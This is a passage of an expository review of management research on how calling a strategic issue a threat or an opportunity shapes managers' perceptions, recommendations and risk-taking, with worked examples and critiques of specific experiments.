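# Threat and opportunity labels on strategic issues, and how managers respond to them

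## What it means to call an issue a threat or an opportunity

In management research, a strategic issue is an event, development or trend that could affect an organisation's ability to reach its goals, such as a new competitor, a strike, a change in regulation or a shift in what customers want. Before managers consider an issue, someone has usually described it in a memo or a briefing, often labelling it a threat or an opportunity. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how much that label affects the attention managers give an issue, the people they consult, the risks they take and the money they commit.

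The planning scholar Igor Ansoff introduced the concept in the 1970s to bring unforeseen events into strategic planning. *Strategic Issues* (Teixeira, Serra and Miller, 2023), a review of 77 papers, lists about twenty later definitions. Many of these count a development as strategic only once decision-makers perceive it as important. The reviewers are reasonably uneasy about that, because whole industries have failed to notice developments in time. The word "could" in the definition above allows for issues that nobody has noticed yet.

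Dutton, Fahey and Narayanan (1983), in *Toward understanding strategic issue diagnosis*, gave the name "strategic issue diagnosis" to the process by which managers notice an issue, interpret it and judge whether to act. The process rarely runs in neat stages, because the issues are ambiguous, overlap and come with too little data for a formal calculation. Dutton (1993), in *Interpretations on Automatic*, argued that conditions inside organisations can also put decision-makers "on automatic", so that they apply a ready-made category to an issue with little conscious effort.

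Take an invented company that sells and repairs dishwashers for restaurants in one region. A rival arrives with a cheaper machine, and an assistant writes to the managing director:

> A rival has entered our region with a machine priced 20 per cent below ours. This is a threat, and the board should discuss our response in March.

The assistant could equally have written:

> A rival has entered our region with a machine priced 20 per cent below ours. This is an opportunity, and the board should discuss our response in March.

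Either version is defensible. The rival may take restaurant customers, or it may persuade small cafés to buy their first machine, which will eventually need repairs. *Structuring Strategic Problems* (Gooding, 1989), a dissertation on how managers frame decisions, describes a similar split over a competitor's promotional campaign. Managers who assume the competitor will gain sales at their expense see an attack and may cut prices, while those who look at the industry as a whole expect everyone's sales to rise and may propose a joint promotion.

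The threat or opportunity label is the word used in the memo. Threat perception is how far the director actually sees the rival as a threat, and it need not match the label. Gooding insists that although an experimenter can present a problem in different ways, the frame that matters is the one the manager forms. A director who has been hoping for a reason to enter the café market may read the threat memo and see an opportunity.

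In 1982, Meyer studied how hospitals responded to a physicians' strike, in work that Gooding summarises. One administrator treated the strike as a crisis, tried to sit it out and ran up substantial losses. Another saw it as a "good experiment", changed the hospital's operations quickly and made a profit. The interpretations may not have caused these results, because Meyer traced them to each hospital's shared beliefs, which could have affected performance in other ways.

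### Dutton and Jackson's model

In 1987, Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson published the standard account of how such interpretations form and what they lead to. Of the 66 later papers in Teixeira and colleagues' sample, 38 used the threat–opportunity pair, far more than used any other scheme.

Dutton and Jackson's model assumes that strategic issues are ambiguous. A manager cannot work out from first principles how a cheaper rival will affect the business in three years, so they sort the issue into a familiar category. The idea comes from the psychology of categorisation, in which people classify an object by how many features it shares with a typical member of a category. Sorting saves effort because it reduces many different situations to a few kinds and connects a new case to remembered ones and the responses to them.

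In the model, a typical threat is a negative situation in which loss is likely and the manager has relatively little control. A typical opportunity is a positive situation in which gain is likely and the manager has a fair amount of control. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, by George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, reviews later measurements that support loss or gain and control as separate dimensions, but not a distinct positive–negative dimension. Both categories imply urgency and difficulty, so labeling the rival an opportunity doesn't give the director a reason to relax.

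A manager can classify an issue from the facts or from a label such as "threat". The director notes that the rival is 20 per cent cheaper, so loss looks likely, and that the company cannot stop it from selling, so the company has little control. From these facts the director concludes that the issue is a threat. If the director reads the word "threat" first, he or she infers the loss and the lack of control from it.

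People can make that inference because they use categories to fill in missing information. In Gooding's example, someone who sees a long-necked white bird swimming cannot see how large its wings are, but assumes that they are large because swans' wings usually are. Psychologists call the assumed feature a default value. Dutton and Jackson proposed that managers likewise assume that missing information about an issue fits the category they have already chosen, and that they process later information in a way that tends to confirm the choice. Neither dishwasher memo mentions whether the rival can afford to keep its price so low. A director who has labelled the rival a threat will probably assume that it can, while one who has labelled it an opportunity may assume that the price is a launch offer, or that the machine is flimsy and will need frequent repair. Both directors may be unaware that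 they are making an assumption.

Dutton and Jackson expected an issue's label to affect participation in resolving it, including how involved top executives are. Researchers usually expect fewer people to take part when the issue is labeled a threat, an idea that Schneider and De Meyer (1991), in *Interpreting and Responding to Strategic Issues*, credit to Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981). When Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner set out to test the participation claim in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, they found no earlier published evidence for it.

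The model also predicts the direction and size of the response. According to Schneider and De Meyer, it predicts that managers who see a threat will put more effort into changing their own organisation than into changing the world outside. Their explanation is that managers find internal events easier to understand and control, so they try to regain control there. The actions should also be large, meaning costly and difficult to carry out. The dishwasher company would reorganise its repair teams or close a depot if its managers saw a threat, but would look outward if they saw an opportunity, perhaps by offering repair contracts to the cafés that buy the cheap machine.

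Gooding tested part of this chain on 180 managers from 98 car-industry suppliers. The data in the case influenced the frame managers adopted, which in turn influenced the corporate strategy they recommended, as the model requires. Because Gooding varied the data rather than a label on the case, the result supports the link from threat perception to strategy but doesn't show whether the label alone has an effect.

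Managers may not think in these categories at all. In a study reported by Teixeira and colleagues, Smith (1995) asked managers to define the problems in narratives about organisations. Of 1,376 definitions, seven used the word "opportunity" and none used "threat". Asking for problems may have discouraged the word "opportunity", though it is less clear why it would have discouraged "threat". Teixeira and colleagues suspect that many experiments produce the pattern they measure, because researchers give participants an issue already framed in terms of threat and opportunity. In *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008) compare these categories with a competing scheme, in which managers judge how urgent an issue is and how feasible it is to resolve. They associate threat and opportunity mainly with automatic, emotional diagnosis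 and the competing scheme with deliberate diagnosis. Teixeira and colleagues report that urgency and feasibility also predicted managers' responses better than threat and opportunity did.

These objections seriously weaken the model as a description of how managers diagnose issues unprompted. They matter less when someone else writes the memo, because the manager then receives an issue that is already framed, as in the laboratory.

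### Prospect theory and the opposite prediction

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky criticised expected utility theory as a description of how people make risky choices. In that theory, a person weights the usefulness of each outcome by its probability. They proposed instead that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current situation. People tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains and to seek it when choosing among losses.

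Their best-known demonstration, which Gooding reproduces, concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78 per cent chose the gamble. The programmes were the same in both versions, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average.

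The theory explains these choices by the shape of its value function, v(x), which is the value a person attaches to a change of x from the reference point, with v(0) = 0. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe this function as concave for gains, convex for losses and steeper for losses than for gains. Concavity means that each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and the certain rescue has a higher value than the gamble. Convexity means that each further death takes away a little less value than the one before, so v(−400) is worse than two-thirds of v(−600), and the gamble has a higher value than the certain loss. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this arithmetic leaves out.) The first version of the problem sets the reference point at 600 dead, so survivors count as gains, and the second sets it at nobody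 dead, so deaths count as losses. Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses is called gain-loss framing.

The basic pattern has held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the 1979 methods with 4,098 participants in 19 countries, and 94 per cent of the items replicated, with somewhat smaller effects. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a registered replication of a related problem, found that 84 per cent of participants were risk-averse for gains and that risk aversion was clearly weaker for losses. However, the effect weakens when the same person answers both versions, according to *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*. The pattern also reverses at low probabilities. According to *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China*, people take risks for an unlikely gain, as in a lottery, and avoid risk when facing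 an unlikely loss, which is why they buy insurance. Managers who see a small chance that the rival will bankrupt the company would therefore be expected to avoid risk.

By Dutton and Jackson's definition, a threat makes loss likely, and prospect theory predicts that people seek risk when loss is likely. The theory therefore predicts that a director who reads the threat memo will be tempted to risk a lot of money on the company's own budget machine, in the hope of losing no customers, and will resist a modest discount that locks in a small, certain loss. It also predicts that the same director will be careful after reading the opportunity memo.

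Much of the management literature supports the opposite view. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed threat rigidity, the tendency under threat to use less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses. On that view, the threat memo leads to tighter approvals and more of what the company already does, while the opportunity memo frees the director to experiment. George and colleagues note that the two theories seem to contradict each other directly, and propose that one concerns the loss of resources and the other the loss of control.

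Some of the conflict arises because the theories cover different situations. Unlike participants in the disease problem, the director does not know every option or every probability, and the threat category includes a lack of control, which has no counterpart in the gamble. "Risk" also has different meanings. In a gamble, it means the spread of possible outcomes, but management researchers often call any departure from routine or any large commitment risky. Schneider and De Meyer, for example, treat the prediction of large actions under threat as consistent with risk-seeking. Large actions match risk-seeking only loosely, because a large action such as closing a depot may well be the safest option.

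### Changing the word, the odds or the facts

Experimenters who study labels often change different things, and some change several at once. The dishwasher memo lets us consider each change separately. Suppose the sales staff expect 80 per cent of customers to renew their contracts next year, two large customers have asked for a discount, and the rival has no repair staff in the region.

| What the writer changes | Threat version | Opportunity version |
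|---|---|---|
| The word alone | "This is a threat." | "This is an opportunity." |
| The side from which the odds appear | "We expect to lose 20 per cent of our customers." | "We expect to keep 80 per cent of our customers." |
| The facts mentioned | "Two large customers have asked for a discount." | "The rival has no repair staff in the region." |

Changing only the label gives the director no new information about the rival. If the decision changes, the director has presumably used the category to fill in missing details. Outside the laboratory, however, a label is also somebody's opinion. A director who trusts the assistant may reasonably suppose that the assistant had grounds for writing "threat", and may give the word some weight as evidence.

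In gain-loss framing, both versions state the same fact, so the director can work out one from the other by subtraction. In an experiment that Gooding describes, Davis and Bobko (1986) told some participants that an employment programme had placed 39 per cent of its trainees in jobs and told others that it had failed to place 61 per cent. Bateman (1986), by contrast, told some participants that a project had a 30 per cent chance of future success and others that it had a 70 per cent chance. Because these are different facts, a difference in how much the two groups invested is not a sign of bias.

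Readers may interpret equivalent descriptions differently. Gooding cites experiments by Levin and colleagues (1985) that left the probabilities out of a problem. Participants gave the incomplete problem lower ratings than the complete one when the wording was positive, and higher ratings when it was negative. People seem to fill in missing information differently depending on the wording, much as Dutton and Jackson proposed for categories.

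Selecting facts works differently from the other changes. Both statements in the last row of the table are true, but they support different decisions, so a director who responds to them differently has made no mistake in reasoning. The problem is that each statement omits facts, which the director cannot recover by reading more carefully. This is probably the most powerful of the changes, and it is the easiest to confuse with the others. If an experimenter writes a memo that contains the word "threat", the 20 per cent figure and the two unhappy customers, and managers respond more cautiously, the experimenter cannot tell which of these made them cautious. The result is therefore weak evidence of what changing only the word would do.

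An AI drafter, an AI system that writes the memo, summary or option paper that brings an issue to a decision-maker, can make all of these changes in a single draft, as can a human assistant. Both would find it hard to avoid leaving facts out. If the managing director asks an AI drafter to cut a forty-page market report to half a page, most of the facts have to go, even if nobody wants to slant the result. A director who receives only the half page has no other version to compare it with.

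## Which facts lead managers to see a threat: Jackson and Dutton's two studies

Dutton and Jackson derived the features of a typical threat from theory in 1987. A year later they published two studies of how managers use the words "threat" and "opportunity". In the first, they surveyed managers about what they associate with each word, and in the second, they ran an experiment to test whether people who read about those features choose the matching word. Gooding describes both studies in his 1989 dissertation and then runs a similar experiment with more concrete facts, like those in a business memo.

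In the survey, general managers and strategic planners identified the attributes of threats and of opportunities. Three contrasts best distinguished the two categories: loss or gain, negative or positive, and little control or a fair amount of it. The model had predicted all three. Other attributes distinguished them poorly or not at all. Managers linked "major issue" with both, so a director who reads that the rival's arrival is a major issue can't tell from that whether it is a threat or an opportunity. "A crisis" was distinctive of only one category, presumably threat.

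For the experiment, Jackson and Dutton gave MBA alumni eight scenarios, each about a different issue. They varied whether the attributes in a scenario were distinctive of one category or ambiguous, and asked the alumni how they would describe the issue. Alumni who read attributes distinctive of a threat said the issue was a threat. The effect varied between scenarios, but the issues were confounded with their order of presentation, so Jackson and Dutton could not tell which caused the variation.

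The experiment shows less than it may seem to, because at least one of its descriptions comes close to defining the label. It described an opportunity as having "much to gain, but little to lose", so people who then chose "opportunity" mostly showed that they knew what the word means. Gooding calls such descriptions "social cues" or "primes", and suggests that they are one level above the facts. A manager who reads that raw materials are getting more expensive may first conclude that the situation is negative and that a loss is likely, and only then see a threat. Jackson and Dutton tested the last step, from those conclusions to the label, but a memo writer usually starts with the facts.

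### The threat bias

Jackson and Dutton concluded that threat and opportunity are not necessarily opposite ends of one scale. If they were, the dishwasher director would need only one score for the cheap rival, because any fact that made it more of a threat would make it less of an opportunity by the same amount. A probable loss or a lack of control does work roughly this way, since it suggests a threat and counts against an opportunity. But knowing that an issue is major leaves it ambiguous, because both threats and opportunities can be major. A crisis suggests a threat, but the absence of a crisis doesn't suggest an opportunity, because most weeks without a crisis don't bring an opportunity either.

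Jackson and Dutton also concluded that managers are more sensitive to the characteristics of threats than to those of opportunities. This threat bias is separate from their claim that threats and opportunities are not mirror images, since managers could be equally alert to both even if the two categories were independent.

The bias matters most when the signs are mixed. A memo might report that two large customers have asked for a discount and that the rival has no repair staff in the region. If the bias holds, the discount requests will affect the director's view more than the rival's lack of repair staff, even if both facts matter equally to the business. A writer who includes one good fact for every bad one may still leave the director seeing a threat.

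A threat bias is also different from pessimism. A manager can expect most developments to turn out well and still react more strongly to bad signs than to good ones. Gooding found a hint of such optimism when he asked managers three times whether a fictional company's environment presented opportunities or threats, on a scale from +4 to −4. The average answer leaned towards opportunities by about one point each time, although his design used both good and bad facts. This neither supports nor refutes the threat bias, because it concerns managers' initial outlook and not how much a fact changes it.

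To compare how sensitive managers are to signs of threat and signs of opportunity, an experimenter needs signs of equal strength, but there is no obvious unit for judging whether "little control" is as threatening as "much to gain" is promising. Some of the apparent bias toward threat could come from stronger threat descriptions. The finding is plausible, partly because losses also weigh more than gains in prospect theory, but it gives no reliable figure for how many good facts would offset a bad one.

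### Gooding's car-parts company

Gooding studied four frames, whereas Jackson and Dutton had studied two. In his scheme, threats and opportunities are probable losses and gains that come from outside the organisation, and weaknesses and strengths are probable losses and gains that come from inside it. He left out control as a separate feature because he suspected that it largely reflects the same division between inside and outside, since managers probably feel more in control of their own organisation than of its environment.

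To find suitable facts, he first asked 52 managers at 16 Michigan car-industry suppliers to rate 40 unwelcome developments. Twenty-three of them rated how well each development fitted their image of an externally caused problem, and the other 29 did the same for an internally caused one. He used the ratings to choose some facts that suggested a threat, some that suggested a weakness and some that fitted both about equally well.

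| Suggests a threat | Suggests a weakness | Fits either |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign markets are closing to the company's exports | The company is failing to attract and keep very competent staff | Competitors are introducing more efficient production methods |
| Raw materials cost more | Buyers are less satisfied with the product | Suppliers are delivering less reliably |
| The company is losing access to suppliers of raw materials | The company is adapting badly to new production technology | Substitute products are improving |
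| Population shifts are reducing demand | Management is responding less effectively to operational needs | Buyers are less willing to pay a premium price |

The right-hand column includes more efficient competitors, which is a little surprising because they look like a clear threat. Managers apparently also took them as a sign that their own company had fallen behind. The dishwasher rival probably belongs in this column too. A machine that costs 20 per cent less may be an external threat or a sign that the company's own machine is too expensive to make.

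The 180 managers in the main experiment had an average of about 15 years in the industry, and 83 per cent sat on their company's top policy and planning committee. Each read about Clark, an invented maker of hydraulic lines. The description began with neutral information about Clark's size and age, then gave four facts from a single column of the table. These facts appeared either in their unwelcome form or reversed, so that raw materials became cheaper and demand rose.

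The managers then rated Clark on two scales from −4 to +4, each averaging the answers to four questions. The threat–opportunity questions covered the industry's profit margins, sales, and attractiveness, and whether the environment presented opportunities or threats. The weakness–strength questions covered Clark's productivity, competitive position, management, and strengths or weaknesses.

Managers' threat–opportunity ratings depended most on whether the facts suggested gains or losses, which alone accounted for 40 per cent of the variation. Gooding's fitted equation implies that changing the external facts from bad to good moved the average rating by about 3.7 points on the eight-point range, while the same change in the ambiguous facts moved it by only about 1.2 points. Managers therefore distinguished between external trouble and other kinds, as he had predicted.

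The distinction was far from complete, though. Changing the external facts from bad to good also moved the weakness–strength rating by about 2.2 points, even though none of those facts described Clark's management or productivity. Managers who read that export markets were closing thought less of both the company and its environment. A writer who chooses facts to make a rival look dangerous may therefore unintentionally make the director's own staff look less capable.

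Gooding expected managers' habits of thought to determine how they interpreted the ambiguous facts. Before the experiment, he asked them to list up to five factors that would significantly affect their firm's performance over the next three years, and to classify each as internal or external. Managers who habitually thought of external factors were no more likely than other managers to see the ambiguous facts as a threat or an opportunity. He reasonably suspected that his measure was at fault, because it allowed only two kinds of habit. Other characteristics of managers could still matter. *An investigation of the effects of organizational factors and personal characteristics* proposes a model in which top executives' perceptions of the same development depend partly on their firm's strategy, and tests whether their personal characteristics matter too.

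Gooding's method complicates using these results to check the threat bias. He collected only unwelcome facts and assumed that their opposites would be equally good signs of opportunity. That assumption, which he lists among the study's limitations, may be wrong if threat and opportunity are not mirror images. His scale also puts threat and opportunity at opposite ends, so a manager who saw a great deal of both would score about zero, the same as one who saw neither.

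Oddly, answers to the question that used the words "opportunities" and "threats" correlated only weakly with answers about margins, sales and the attractiveness of the industry. They correlated more strongly with answers about whether Clark had strengths or weaknesses. Some managers may have thought that an industry with shrinking margins still offered a strong company plenty of opportunities. The questions about opportunities and strengths also had similar wording, which could have produced some of the correlation between them.

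### How perceptions change

In the next part of the scenario, Gooding's managers read three new facts, which for 121 of them conflicted with their first impression. The managers moved readily towards the view that the new facts supported. Gooding had predicted that most would keep their original frame and that only certain combinations of old and new facts would change it. Dutton and Jackson had also expected managers to read later information as confirming their first classification.

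First impressions partly persisted. Among the 46 managers whose new facts concerned threats or opportunities, the first rating accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in the next one. These managers also changed their minds more when the new facts were results, such as narrower profit margins at Clark, than when they were earlier signs, such as new firms entering the market. This last finding is only suggestive, because there were so few managers and the pattern was the opposite for strengths and weaknesses.

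These managers could also change their minds easily, because they had no history with Clark, had not defended a strategy for it to a board, and received new facts that all pointed the same way. A director who spent last year telling the board that cheap machines were no danger would probably find it harder. The experiment shows that managers can revise a first classification, which is some evidence against a strong version of the confirmation claim, but it did not test the conditions in which people are most likely to resist doing so.

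Gooding was particularly interested in what he called reframing, in which a manager reinterprets old facts that have not changed. Suppose a manager reads that buyers will no longer pay a premium price and sees this as a threat. If the manager then learns that the industry is doing well, he or she might decide that the trouble with prices must be Clark's own fault and reclassify the same fact as a weakness. Gooding expected reframing when the original facts were ambiguous, since only ambiguous facts fit both frames.

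His abstract reports that managers were more likely to reinterpret ambiguous facts than distinctive ones, but the evidence is thin. The combination of conditions he predicted would produce reframing had no detectable effect. In general, good news about the industry made managers more favourable towards Clark too, the reverse of what reframing requires. A small effect in the expected direction appeared once he adjusted for the managers' ratings on the other scale. It accounted for 2 per cent of the variation, and it lost statistical significance when he dropped the question about opportunities and threats, which had given odd results. Gooding himself calls the effects marginal in size. It is safer to conclude that managers updated their view of Clark as a whole when the news changed, and that few if any reinterpreted what they had read earlier.

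Outside the laboratory, managers also look for information themselves. *Information gathering and changes in threat and opportunity perceptions* (Anderson and Nichols, 2007) tracked how managers gathered information over time as they dealt with an ambiguous strategic issue. Managers who spent more time searching came to see the issue as more of a threat, while those who found more diverse information came to see it as less of a threat. Neither search time nor the diversity of information affected how much they saw it as an opportunity.

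The lack of any effect on opportunity supports Jackson and Dutton's claim that the categories are not opposites. If they were, whatever made an issue look more threatening would also have made it look less promising. The rise in threat perception also fits a threat bias, since a manager who notices bad signs more readily than good ones will collect more of them in a longer search. This is a guess, and it would need to account for why diverse information had the opposite effect. Perhaps varied sources are more likely to include someone with a reason not to worry.

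Cause and effect are less certain here than in an experiment, because the managers decided for themselves how long to search. A longer search could make a manager more alarmed, but growing alarm could also lead a manager to keep searching. If Anderson and Nichols are right that the search affects the alarm, the dishwasher director would become more worried after another week of reading reports about the rival's prices, and less worried after a week of calling café owners, repair staff and a parts supplier.

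### Writing a threat without the word

These results mean that a writer can lead a manager to see a threat without ever using the word. The assistant at the dishwasher company could send this memo:

> A rival has entered our region with a machine priced 20 per cent below ours. Two large customers have asked for a discount. Steel prices have risen again this quarter, and fewer restaurants are opening than last year.

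Every sentence in the memo could be true, and none of them labels or interprets the facts. Two of the additions, more expensive materials and weaker demand, come almost directly from Gooding's list of threatening facts. The assistant could just as easily have included other facts that might be true in the same week: the rival has no repair staff, several cafés have just bought their first dishwasher, and renewals of repair contracts are holding up.

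The director would probably also infer things that the memo leaves out. Clark's managers rated the industry's future profit margins and sales after reading four facts that included neither figure. They may have filled the gaps with default values from the category they had chosen, or they may have made sensible forecasts, since more expensive materials often reduce margins. These explanations are hard to tell apart, but under either one, the writer's choice of facts affects what readers believe about things the writer never mentioned.

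Leaving out the word "threat" also makes the influence harder to notice. A director who disagrees with "this is a threat" can ask the assistant to justify it. The memo about steel and restaurants contains no such sentence, so the director would have to ask which other facts the assistant had considered.

It is less clear how much a writer can influence readers by leaving out one fact. In each part of the scenario, Gooding's managers received only good facts or only bad ones, all from one column of his table. Most memos mix good and bad facts, and most directors already know something about their industry. Swapping one fact in a mixed memo should have a smaller effect than replacing all four, though the threat bias suggests that adding a bad fact would have a larger effect than adding a good one.

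### From perception to recommendation

Jackson and Dutton, in their two studies, and Anderson and Nichols measured only perception. A director could see the rival as a serious threat and still act no differently. Gooding also asked managers, at the end of the scenario, to rate eleven strategies for Clark over the next three years.

Managers who saw a threat tended to recommend withdrawal, which could mean temporarily cutting back operations, selling or closing part of the business, or selling all of it. Managers who saw an opportunity favoured concentration, which means putting resources into selling the current product to the current market. Those who saw strengths were more inclined to diversify. Managers who saw weaknesses did not favour any of the eleven strategies. Gooding speculates that managers who see mainly weaknesses may feel that the company cannot carry out any strategy, including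 a retreat.

The withdrawal result fits Dutton and Jackson's prediction that managers respond to a threat with large changes inside their own organisation. The opportunity result fits less well, because the two expected managers to direct their response outside the organisation, and concentration mostly means doing more of what the organisation already does.

The managers' perceptions explained about 20 per cent of the variation in support for withdrawal and 10 per cent for concentration. Once Gooding accounted for these perceptions, the facts explained no significant further variation in the recommendations, which suggests that the facts influenced the recommendations through the managers' interpretation of them. Managers who read the same facts but interpreted them differently also tended to make different recommendations.

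That evidence is weaker than the evidence that facts change perceptions, because Gooding could randomly assign the facts but not the perceptions. A cautious manager might both rate the environment as threatening and prefer to sell part of the business, without the first causing the second. The managers had also answered questions about threats and opportunities three times before they saw the list of strategies, which may have encouraged them to connect the two. Finally, recommending that an imaginary company close part of its business takes much less resolve than closing a real depot whose staff one knows.

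## The same business memo worded as threat or opportunity: experiments on risk-taking

The managers in Gooding's study recommended strategies for Clark without knowing how likely each one was to succeed, so their answers cannot show whether people take more or less risk under threat. Prospect theory and the threat-rigidity thesis disagree on this point. To study it, psychologists wrote short business memos that offer a choice between a sure result and a gamble with stated odds. Participants play an executive and choose one. When both options are worth the same on average, the share of participants who choose the gamble is a reasonable measure of risk-taking, and experimenters can compare that share between two wordings of the memo.

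Highhouse and Yüce (1996) ran two experiments, with 244 and 84 participants. They used one problem about a gain and one about a loss, and worded each to stress either opportunity or threat. Participants took more risk under the opportunity wording than under the threat wording. Separately, they took more risk on the loss problem than on the gain problem.

The effect of the wording fits the view that threats make people cautious, while the effect of whether the problem involves gains or losses fits prospect theory. Both can be true if facing a threat is different from facing a loss. According to Wang and Xin, in *Social-Organizational Knowledge and Managerial Decision-Making*, Highhouse and Yüce argued for this distinction, suggesting that gains and losses affect the perspective from which people decide, while the threat or opportunity wording affects how they perceive the risk. A company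 facing a lawsuit, for example, has a loss problem because it can only lose money or stay where it is. Its director may still see a good chance of winning in court as an opportunity to avoid paying.

The loss result is hard to interpret, though, because the gain problem was a joint venture and the loss problem was a lawsuit. A lawsuit letter from Wang and Xin's own research illustrates how much else can differ. In it, a company president writes that a firm is threatening to sue over a patent and will settle for a third of the year's expected revenue. The lawyers see a two-thirds chance of winning and paying nothing, and a one-third chance of losing the entire year's revenue. Both options cost a third of revenue on average, but readers may prefer one for reasons that don't apply to a joint venture. Some may want to fight because the accusation seems unfair, or because paying one claimant may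 attract others. Others may settle because losing a year's revenue would finish the company.

When Wang and Xin gave this letter to 93 American students in neutral wording, 67.7 per cent chose to go to court. Only 46.2 per cent did so when the expected loss was two-thirds of revenue. Both cases involved a loss, so changing the stakes alone made a difference of more than 20 percentage points. More than half of the students also changed at least one answer when told to imagine a company with 10 employees instead of 1,050, or the reverse, although some may have changed because they were asked the same question again. Problems that differ in subject and stakes could easily produce different amounts of risk-taking even if nobody cared whether they involved gains or losses.

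The subject of the decision seems to matter in other experiments as well. Highhouse and Paese (1996) found that a problem's domain, meaning whether the underlying situation is good or bad, had an effect when jobs were at stake but not when money was. Wang and Xin report a similar pattern in versions of the disease problem. With 600 patients, 40 per cent of one group of American students gambled when the wording was about lives saved and 68 per cent when it was about lives lost. With six patients, the figures were 64 and 70 per cent, so the framing effect almost disappeared. A director deciding whether to close a depot may therefore respond differently from one deciding how much to spend on advertising, even if both have read about the same rival.

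### The joint-venture memo in Beijing

Xie and Wang avoided the confound by writing a gain version and a loss version of the same joint-venture memo. They presented the experiment at a conference in 2001 and published it in 2003. The participants were 142 student volunteers from two universities in Beijing, who played a newly appointed vice-president who had nobody to consult and no further information. Each read one of four versions in Chinese.

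In the memo, the head of a special team reports on a new project. The company can compete with another firm, ATC, and get either a large or a small share of the market, or it can work with ATC for a guaranteed result.

| | Compete, large share | Compete, small share | Team up with ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain memo | 22% return | 10% return | 14% return |
| Loss memo | 10% loss | 22% loss | 14% loss |

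The opportunity and threat versions differ only in how they state the same odds. In the opportunity version, the team leader writes that the chance of a large market share is high and puts it at one in three. In the threat version, the team leader writes that the chance of a small share is high and puts it at two in three. The two statements are equivalent because a company that competes gets either a large share or a small one.

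The word "high" complicates this. Most people would call a two-in-three chance high, but not a one-in-three chance, so the number in the opportunity version hardly supports the opinion given with it. A student who trusted the team leader might have concluded that the true chance of a large share was better than one in three, but a student who read the threat version had no reason to think so. The experiment therefore changes both which side of the odds students see and which outcome the expert's opinion favours.

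The sentences that Xie and Wang varied also don't contain the words "threat" or "opportunity". Wang and Xin describe the manipulation as presenting the same outcomes as either a success rate or a failure rate. This is closer to telling the dishwasher director that the company will keep 80 per cent of its customers, or lose 20 per cent, than to adding the sentence "This is a threat." Any effect it has is only indirect evidence about the label alone.

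The share of students who chose to compete, the risky option, was as follows:

| | Opportunity wording | Threat wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gain memo | 69.4% (25 of 36) | 69.7% (23 of 33) |
| Loss memo | 59.5% (22 of 37) | 30.6% (11 of 36) |

The wording made no difference in the gain memo. In the loss memo, students who read the opportunity wording were almost twice as likely to compete, a gap of 29 percentage points. This agrees with Highhouse and Yüce's result. Because the groups were small, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 7 to 51 points.

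Across the two memos combined, the effect of wording was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). If wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 7.5 per cent of such experiments, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. The data also do not establish that wording matters for losses but not for gains. The wording effect was about 29 points larger in the loss memo than in the gain memo, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about −2 to +60 points, and so includes zero. Wang and Xin likewise report no interaction between the wording and the situation.

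### Why the gain and loss memos are not comparable

Wang and Xin treat the higher rate of competing in the gain memo as the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. The memo's own figures suggest a simpler explanation. The average return from competing in the gain memo is:

(1/3 × 22%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 14%

This equals the certain return from teaming up with ATC, so the gamble is fair. In the loss memo, the average loss from competing is:

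(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 22%) = 18%

In the loss memo, teaming up loses 14 per cent for certain, while competing loses 18 per cent on average. On a $1 million investment, those losses are $140,000 and $180,000. A student who was indifferent to risk would team up in the loss memo and have no reason to prefer either option in the gain memo.

The problem arose because Xie and Wang kept the odds of each market share the same in both memos. The extreme figure of 22 per cent has a one-in-three chance in the gain memo but a two-in-three chance in the loss memo, where it goes with the small share. To mirror the gain memo, the loss memo would have needed to give the large share a two-in-three chance, which would have made the average loss 14 per cent.

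The students who declined to compete in the loss memo, and so took the sure loss, chose as prospect theory predicts. Under the theory, people will accept a somewhat unfavourable gamble to avoid a sure loss, but a four-point disadvantage is too large. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the pain of a loss grows in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.88. On that estimate, the pain is about 10.2 for the sure loss and about 12.7 for the gamble. Adjusting the probabilities as the theory requires does not change that order.

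The gain memo, where the gamble is fair, is harder to reconcile with prospect theory, because about 70 per cent of students chose to compete when the theory predicts a slight preference for the sure return. But students playing the role of a new vice-president may like competing, or may think an ambitious executive would compete. The experiment had no mirror-image loss memo, so its results cannot separate such a preference for competing from an attitude to gains.

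Xie and Wang also asked students how well ten phrases described the problem, five associated with opportunity and five with threat. Students saw more opportunity in the gain memo, and Wang and Xin argue that this perception made them more willing to take risks. The evidence for this is weak because the opportunity phrases included "Success is likely" and "May gain and unlikely to lose", which fairly describe a memo in which every outcome is a profit. The better odds could have raised both the opportunity scores and the number of students who chose to compete, even if seeing more opportunity did not itself lead students to compete.

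The poor odds of competing cannot explain the difference between the two wordings of the loss memo, because both groups faced the same gamble and the same sure loss. Of the students who read the opportunity wording, 59.5 per cent competed, compared with 30.6 per cent of those who read the threat wording. Competing lost more on average than accepting the sure loss, so the more cautious response to the threat wording was the better one here. If the figures had favoured competing, the same caution would have cost money.

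The team leader's use of "high" might explain part of the effect, but only if it changed students' beliefs a great deal. In the loss memo, competing breaks even with teaming up only if the chance of a large share is two in three, twice the figure given. In the gain memo, any chance above one in three makes competing the better option, so students who took "high" seriously should have responded more readily there, but the wording had no effect on their choices. This suggests that students were not simply revising the odds upwards, though many may have wanted to compete for other reasons, which would hide a small revision.

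### The opposite result in Hong Kong

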